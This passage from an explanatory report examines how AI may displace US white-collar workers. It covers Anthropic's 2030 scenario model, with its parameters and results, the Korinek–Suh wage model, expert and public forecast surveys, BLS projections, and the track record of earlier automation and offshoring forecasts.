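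The 10 percent shows how heavily professionals depend on other white-collar employers. Suppose 100 laid-off professionals would normally find 90 white-collar jobs and 10 others. If white-collar employers hired a third fewer of them, only 60 would find such jobs, and 40 instead of the usual 10 would have to find work elsewhere or stay unemployed. The figure doesn't show how many professionals could leave white-collar work if they had to, because most have had little reason to leave when another office job paid better.

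Many displaced workers would also be competing for the same vacancies. Normally, a marketing analyst's degree also helps them get jobs in sales, consulting or project management. When AI reduces hiring in all of these fields, a degree can still give an applicant an advantage, but there are fewer jobs to apply for. Work in other fields can require new training. Someone with a finance degree, for example, would still need an apprenticeship to become an electrician.

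The economist Sarah Bana compared people who lost jobs in the same state and year, and found that those from occupations that were shrinking locally were out of work for significantly longer and earned less once they found a job. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between occupations, such as some always paying less. But it uses short-term local declines, which a worker could escape by moving to another state. Moving would help little if AI reduced demand for the occupation everywhere. Partly for this reason, Korinek and colleagues assume in their more disruptive scenarios that changing occupation becomes harder than in the past.

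Workers who do move into a different occupation can also affect those already in it. If many displaced office clerks went into child care, for example, they could make it harder for existing child care workers to find jobs, even though AI can do little of that work.

### Layoffs in a recession

Losing a job reduces later earnings more in a recession. Huckfeldt's estimates for the same baseline group imply that, more than two years after a layoff, people who had moved to a lower-paid occupation earned about 14 percent less than before if they lost their job in normal times and 24 percent less if they lost it in a recession. Employers become choosier in a downturn, so more of the people they turn away have to accept work that doesn't use their skills.

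Firms tend to delay layoffs due to automation until a downturn, a pattern Goldman's Joseph Briggs found in past data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If employers do the same with AI, experienced professionals could keep their jobs for several more years and then lose them in a downturn, when new ones are hard to find.

### Graduates who miss out on a first job

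Young people who aren't hired have no previous wage to compare with, so economists estimate their losses by comparing them with graduates who entered a better job market. Earnings records show that some graduates of subjects exposed to AI now work in shops and restaurants.

Research cited by Huckfeldt and by Manning and Aguirre shows that people who enter the labour market in a recession earn less for years afterwards. Nearly half of their initial wage gap comes from starting in a lower-paid occupation, much as displaced workers lose earnings when they have to change occupation. The losses are larger for less skilled entrants.

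A graduate who starts on 10 percent less pay than expected loses about half a year's pay in total, even if the gap closes steadily over ten years. Someone aged 23 has decades to recover, but missing a first job also means missing the training that comes with it.

Recessions are an imperfect guide to the effects of AI. After a recession, hiring picks up and graduates who took shop jobs can move into office work. If AI keeps reducing junior posts, there may be fewer openings to move into, and each year's new graduates will compete for them too. On the other hand, a recession reduces hiring almost everywhere, while AI may leave demand for nurses and teachers intact. A student who sees the change coming can choose a different career, which is much harder for a 45-year-old accountant.

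### Students choosing less exposed subjects

Students are already responding. Goldman found that they increasingly choose subjects leading to jobs with less AI exposure and stronger growth, Lichtenberg reports.

Total enrolment can understate such a shift, because most students in any year were already enrolled the year before. If a programme had four classes of equal size and the entering class shrank by half, total enrolment would fall by only an eighth in the first year.

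If students turned away from computing, there would eventually be less competition for the remaining junior jobs. But most students who started degrees in 2026 will graduate around 2030, when the job market may look different. Students who followed Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to avoid radiology would have missed a decade of rising demand. If students overreact in the same way to a weak market for junior developers, employers could face a shortage.

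Such a shift would also make AI's effects harder to measure. Employment of young developers could fall because fewer people train as developers, and payroll records alone would not distinguish this from a fall in demand. Pay would help to tell them apart, because employers would have to offer more if graduates were scarce but not if demand had fallen.

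## Models and forecasts of when displacement comes

Forecasts of AI's effect on white-collar work range from almost no change by 2030 to the loss of more than a fifth of the jobs. Forecasters disagree more about what employers will do with AI than about how capable it will become.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The most detailed model comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. In it, Korinek and colleagues describe a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario for the US economy in 2030. They don't present these as predictions or assign them probabilities.

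The model divides workers into white-collar occupations, which make up 62.4 percent of employment, and all other occupations, from cooks to electricians, which make up the remaining 37.6 percent. In the model, AI affects only white-collar tasks. Each performance of a task, such as a single contract review, counts as an instance.

| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
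| *m*: share of all human work made up of tasks AI affects | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| *d*: diffusion, the share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| *a*: productivity gain per instance (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| *ψ*: share of AI use that automates | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| *ρ*: new human tasks per automated task | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *μ*: effectiveness of a job search in the other group, relative to one's own | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

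A gain of 0.45 means productivity rises by about 57 percent (*e*^0.45 ≈ 1.57). All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, with *m* at 0.14 and *d* at 0.10. The estimate for *m* comes from observed exposure. The estimate for *d* comes from surveys of firms' AI use, scaled down because adopters use AI for only part of their work. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

Another input, *σ*, measures how readily buyers substitute one task for another, and it is 0.5 in every scenario. If AI cuts the labour needed to review a contract by 10 percent and the price falls by as much, buyers want only about 5 percent more reviews, so lawyers' total hours on reviews fall by about 5 percent.

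For small changes, a simple rule gives the growth in other employment once everyone displaced from white-collar work has found a new job:

(1 − *ρ*)*ψmd* + (1 − *σ*)(1 − *ψ*)*mda*

The first term is the work that AI automates, minus the new tasks people get. The second is the labour that AI saves when it assists people, minus the extra work that lower costs bring in. AI doesn't change the size of the labour force in this model, so other occupations gain all the workers that white-collar occupations lose. Because the white-collar group is larger, its percentage loss is only about 0.6 times (0.376/0.624) the percentage gain in other occupations.

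In the substantial scenario, people and firms use AI for 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percent, of all human work. The first term is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.0675, and the second is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.0068. Other employment therefore grows by about 7.4 percent, and white-collar employment falls by about 4.5 percent. Almost all of the fall comes from automation. The paper gives a fall of 3.9 percent, mainly because it counts from mid-2026 instead of 2024 and so leaves out about half a point.

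The rule is too inaccurate for the extreme scenario, in which AI removes the need for people in about 28 percent of all work. The whole workforce then has to spread over the remaining 72 percent, so other employment grows by 39 percent (1/0.72 ≈ 1.39), not 28. The rule gives a 17.0 percent fall in white-collar employment, whereas the exact solution is a fall of 23.4 percent from 2024. The paper reports a fall of 21.5 percent from mid-2026, after allowing for the time that pay and employment take to adjust.

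| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| White-collar unemployment rate | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Overall unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| White-collar pay, relative to no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, relative to no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
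| Economic output, relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

The US has about 102 million white-collar workers, so these falls amount to roughly 500,000, 4 million and 22 million jobs. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, projects that about 25 of every 1,000 US workers will have to leave white-collar work by 2030 in the substantial scenario. Of those 25, 18 will have found work in other occupations by then and seven will still be looking.

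### Why the scenarios look alike until 2028

Korinek and colleagues find that almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. All three start from the same position, and both *m* and *d* follow S-shaped curves, which rise slowly at first. AI's effect depends on their product, so it grows even more slowly at first. The paper's equations imply the following shares of all human work done with AI.

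| Scenario | Mid-2026 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 2.2% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 3.9% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 7.5% | 30% |

By the start of 2028, employers in the substantial scenario would want about 1 percent fewer white-collar workers than in mid-2026, or about a million fewer. An ordinary hiring slump could also eliminate that many jobs, so economists might be unable to tell the substantial scenario from the modest one until 2028 or 2029. In the extreme scenario, the fall would already be close to 4 percent, which would be much easier to detect.

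The scenarios diverge late partly because the researchers chose values for 2030 and drew curves to them from 2026. The exercise therefore shows that a large effect could stay hidden for a year or two, but it isn't evidence that one is coming.

Diffusion matters as much as capability because the model multiplies them. An accurate forecast of AI's abilities could therefore still lead to a very inaccurate forecast of job losses. Suppose AI in 2030 is as capable as in the extreme scenario, but people use it for only 20 percent of the instances it could affect, instead of 60 percent. White-collar employment would then fall by about 6 percent from its 2024 level, instead of 23 percent.

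### Lower pay or fewer jobs

Displacement also depends on how quickly pay adjusts. When employers want less white-collar labour, they can keep more workers if pay falls. The main version of the model assumes that each year white-collar pay closes half the gap between its current level and the level at which everyone attached to white-collar work would have a job. The paper also tries other speeds, with these results for the extreme scenario.

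| Share of the pay gap closed each year | White-collar pay, relative to no AI | White-collar employment since mid-2026 | White-collar unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | −42.2% | −1.3% | 2.6% |
| Half | −11.5% | −21.5% | 17.9% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | −28.5% | 24.0% |

The same advance in AI could therefore cut white-collar workers' pay by more than 40 percent or eliminate more than a quarter of their jobs. In the ADP payroll records, base pay has changed little even where young workers' employment has fallen, which suggests that pay adjusts slowly. If so, more of the effect would come through lost jobs.

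Average pay across all workers depends on how easily firms can get more capital, such as computing equipment. In the extreme scenario, average pay ends up 9.2 percent below its no-AI level if capital is hard to expand, and 30.1 percent above that level if investors supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged return.

### Criticisms of the model

Anthropic reports that economists who read a draft raised several objections, and that some doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. In the model, growth is very unlikely, even if demand is elastic. With *σ* at 1.5 and the substantial scenario's other values, white-collar employment grows under the simple rule only if new tasks replace more than 92 percent of the automated ones.

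This is because, in the model, an automated contract review needs no lawyer, no matter how many more reviews customers buy. If a lawyer still had to check and sign each review, higher demand would create more work for lawyers. The dispute is therefore partly about how often AI will complete work without a person. Tests such as the Remote Labor Index measure this more directly than macroeconomic data do.

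Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. In that scenario, annual economic growth is 15.4 percent in 2030, compared with a peak of 4.7 percent during the 1990s technology boom. Other reviewers thought the modest scenario understated what is already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

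Reviewers also pointed out that the model doesn't follow individual workers. In the model, anyone who finds a job in the other group immediately earns that group's pay, whereas real workers who change occupation after losing a job often earn less for years. The model also omits recessions, when firms may make layoffs they have been putting off, and the demand from building data centres.

The model's two groups are too broad to show whether junior lawyers, senior lawyers or office clerks would lose work first. The model also counts nurses and teachers as white-collar, so a programmer who retrains as a nurse hasn't left the group. If jobs such as nursing and teaching keep growing, fewer people may have to leave white-collar work than the model implies.

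### Wages close to full automation

The three scenarios end in 2030, with people still doing all the physical tasks they do now. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) ask what would happen if automation continued until there was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task a person can.

Their model ranks tasks by complexity, for example by how much computation a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do more complex tasks. Everyone in the model always has a job, so displacement lowers wages instead of causing unemployment.

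Automation first raises wages, because plentiful machines make the remaining human tasks the bottleneck. But as it continues, the same number of people crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, until their labour is no longer scarce. The table uses the equations for one of the paper's examples, in which the supply of capital is fixed at ten times that of labour and tasks substitute poorly for each other (*σ* = 0.2).

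| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage, relative to no automation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 6.6 |
| 83% | 6.7 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 91% | 1.0 |

Wages fall by 85 percent while the automated share of tasks rises by only eight percentage points. Pay rises before this fall, so it would give workers no warning. In the O-ring model, labour also becomes more valuable before it becomes worthless, but the fall comes when the last task in a job is automated. In this example, wages reach the bottom while about a tenth of the economy's tasks are still done only by people.

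The turning point depends on how much capital there is. If the supplies of capital and labour were equal, wages would reach the bottom once machines could do half of all tasks. Investment can therefore delay the fall, which makes the timing a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, a 2024 paper that summarises the model, notes that wages may decline even if automation is never complete.

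Korinek and Suh simulate four paths for automation. In one, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and wages keep rising. In another, machines can do every task after 20 years, and wages grow slightly but collapse before then. In a third, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three.

The fourth path is the most relevant to white-collar workers. In it, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, such as those in cognitive jobs, but many harder ones remain. Wages collapse, then start to recover in about the ninth year, once investment has made labour scarce again. A 25-year-old could wait that long, but a 58-year-old accountant probably couldn't. The recovery also depends on people being able to move easily to the remaining tasks.

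Wages could keep growing even after full automation became technically possible if society reserved enough jobs for people, and the paper gives priests and judges as examples. A licensing rule that requires a doctor to read each scan has a similar effect, but a few protected professions would not support wages across the economy.

The 5- and 20-year dates come from a range for AGI that Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023, not from data on tasks or adoption. The simulations are more useful for showing the order in which events could happen than for predicting when they will happen.

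### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030, then forecast what the economy would look like at each level.

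On average, economists gave slow AI progress a probability of 39 percent, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Under slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that would take five days. Under rapid progress, it surpasses all freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are now.

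The economists expected these advances to have little effect on the share of people in white-collar work. The survey counts only business and analytical roles as white-collar work, and these made up 20.4 percent of the labour force in 2025.

| Median forecast of the white-collar share | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, all things considered | 21% | 22% |
| Economists, if progress is rapid | 21% | 20% |
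| AI experts, if progress is rapid | not reported here | 18% |
| Superforecasters, if progress is rapid | not reported here | 16% |

White-collar jobs can decline even if their share of the labour force holds steady, if the labour force shrinks. With rapid AI progress, economists expected the proportion of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050. White-collar workers would then fall from 12.8 percent of adults (0.204 × 62.6) to about 11 percent. The superforecasters' figures imply a larger fall, to about 8.7 percent. These estimates are rough because they combine median answers to separate questions.

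The economists expect labour force participation to fall, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, equivalent to about 10 million jobs, to AI. They estimate AI's share by comparing the forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. Most of the rest of the fall reflects trends such as an ageing population.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that economists forecast an unemployment rate of 6 percent if AI progress is rapid, well below the 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario. Both figures assume very capable AI, but the extreme scenario also assumes that people and firms use it for 60 percent of the instances it could affect by 2030. Survey respondents judged adoption for themselves, and many economists expected it to be slow, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to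 raise productivity.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the variation in experts' long-run forecasts came from disagreement about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. The economists were also very unsure. Their 80 percent range for labour force participation in 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, was 45.5 to 61 percent.

Respondents also ranked broad occupational groups by expected growth to 2030. Most economists expected fewer clerks and more health professionals. But their answers were unrelated to the Eloundou exposure scores, even when they assumed rapid progress. Either they thought exposure was a poor guide to employment, or they hadn't given much thought to particular occupations. Each respondent saw only ten groups, so the rankings are imprecise.

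The survey has other weaknesses. The final sample included 121 of the 4,866 experts invited. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, and that skill may not transfer well to forecasting the labour market in 2050. The survey also closed in February 2026, and its slow level may be out of date for programming because AI agents already finish many day-long software tasks.

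The public expects somewhat more disruption by 2030. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about AI's abilities, its use, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The median estimate for finding such a job was about eight months, compared with about three for a normal job search. When the researchers fed the survey answers into their model, the median result was a 4.2 percent fall in white-collar employment, and the middle half of results ranged from a fall of 1 percent to 9 percent.

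That median is close to the substantial scenario, but this only weakly supports the scenario. Only 3,259 people answered every question the calculation needed. The researchers also took the remaining inputs, including the number of new tasks, from the substantial scenario, which pulls the results towards it.

### Official projections

The US government expects much slower change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, forecasts that total employment will grow 3.5 percent, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, compared with 10.9 percent over the previous decade. An ageing population also limits the number of workers, so slower growth doesn't in itself mean displacement.

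The clearest effect of AI is on office and administrative support, where the bureau expects employment to fall by 4 percent, or 752,100 jobs. TechInformed reports that customer service representatives account for 141,800 of these lost jobs, a 5 percent fall in that occupation. The bureau expects computer and mathematical occupations to grow by 7 percent. It expects even web developers, whom it classes as very highly exposed to AI, to grow by nearly 4 percent.

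The Bureau of Labor Statistics thus expects AI to reduce clerical work and to increase demand for many of the people who build and use computer systems. It forecasts 926,700 more jobs in professional, scientific and technical services, partly because of demand for AI systems and consulting. In its previous projections, for 2024 to 2034, it expected employment of legal secretaries to fall and employment of lawyers to grow, a contrast similar to that between bookkeeping clerks and accountants.

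Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics use exposure scores to choose occupations for closer study, then consider whether AI will replace workers, make them more productive or increase demand for them. According to a bureau presentation, staff build the results into the projections "conservatively". That makes sense because AI's effects are hard to measure, but it means the projections would probably miss a sudden change.

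The official forecast is for customer service employment to fall by 5 percent over ten years, or about half a percent a year. Call centre employment worldwide has already fallen by 5.3 percent in less than three years. The two figures cover different workers, and moving jobs abroad affects them differently, but the official forecast would hold only if the decline were unusually gradual.

The bureau also doesn't forecast the years between 2025 and 2035. An occupation could grow until 2030 and then shrink rapidly, and the projection would show only the net change. The projections are therefore a poor guide to how long the transition will take, even if the 2035 totals turn out to be right.

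### Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs

In the best-known prediction of rapid displacement, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The earliest date in that range, May 2026, passed without anything close to this happening, and the latest is May 2030.

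Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs wouldn't by itself raise unemployment to 10 percent. Suppose there are 7 million such jobs, roughly the number of white-collar workers aged 20 to 24. If half of them disappeared and everyone affected became unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by about two percentage points. It would reach 10 percent only if many experienced workers also lost their jobs or AI caused a recession.

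Amodei's unemployment range is close to the 11.9 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario for the start of 2030. Unemployment in the substantial scenario is only 4.6 percent. So for Amodei's prediction to come true, AI would have to spread through white-collar work extremely quickly and automate nearly all of the work it touches without creating new tasks for people.

The prediction about entry-level jobs is easier to compare with current data. By June 2026, the gap among young workers in the ADP payroll records had reached 19 percent and was growing by just over four percentage points a year. At that pace, it would reach 50 percent in about 2033, three years after Amodei's deadline. The gap may well overstate AI's effect, so this comparison favors the prediction. But AI could begin to improve or spread faster.

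Other executives have made vaguer predictions. Karger and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear, and Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase as saying that AI "will eliminate jobs". Neither quotation gives a number or a date, so these predictions are harder to check than Amodei's and therefore less useful.

Executives of AI companies know what their unreleased systems can do, which helps them forecast AI capabilities but not how law firms, hospitals and courts will respond. Their incentives are also mixed, because a warning about job losses can advertise how powerful a company's product is but can also invite regulation.

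### How earlier forecasts turned out

A similar forecast concerned offshoring, the movement of work to cheaper countries. In 2007 the Princeton economist Alan Blinder estimated that between 22 and 29 percent of US jobs were or would become potentially offshorable within a decade or two. He reasoned that the internet allowed people to deliver many services from anywhere, so education would no longer protect workers as it had. Programmers, accountants and analysts could be at risk.

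Massenkoff and McCrory note that most of the jobs Blinder identified as vulnerable to offshoring still had healthy employment growth a decade later. Blinder had estimated only how many jobs could move abroad. To move them, employers still had to find foreign staff, divide up the work and manage it at a distance, and many decided that the saving wasn't worth the effort. Readers who treated the estimate as a forecast of job losses made the same mistake that people now make with AI exposure scores.

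These occupations grew, but they might have grown faster without offshoring. Some work did move abroad, including many American call centre jobs. But anyone who avoided every offshorable occupation in 2007 would have missed many good careers.

Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate for accountants and Hinton's prediction about radiologists have so far proved similarly poor guides to employment. In all three cases, the forecasters started from what technology could do or would soon be able to do, and paid too little attention to demand, the other tasks in the job, and the cost of reorganising work.

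Massenkoff and McCrory write that the government's occupational projections have usually got the direction right but have added little to extending past trends. If that is also true of the new projections, they are a reasonable guide to gradual decline among office clerks but a poor guide to a sudden departure from past trends, such as AI becoming able to do most junior legal work.

This record favours longer estimates of the transition period, but only moderately, because people remember failed predictions of mass unemployment more readily than failed cautious ones. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane expected computers to complement legal writing and medical diagnosis, but AI can now do much of both. Offshoring also differed from AI in that accountants abroad did not become several times more capable within a few years, so employers who had decided against moving the work had little reason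 to reconsider. Employers who decide against using AI this year may find it much more capable in 2028 and reconsider.
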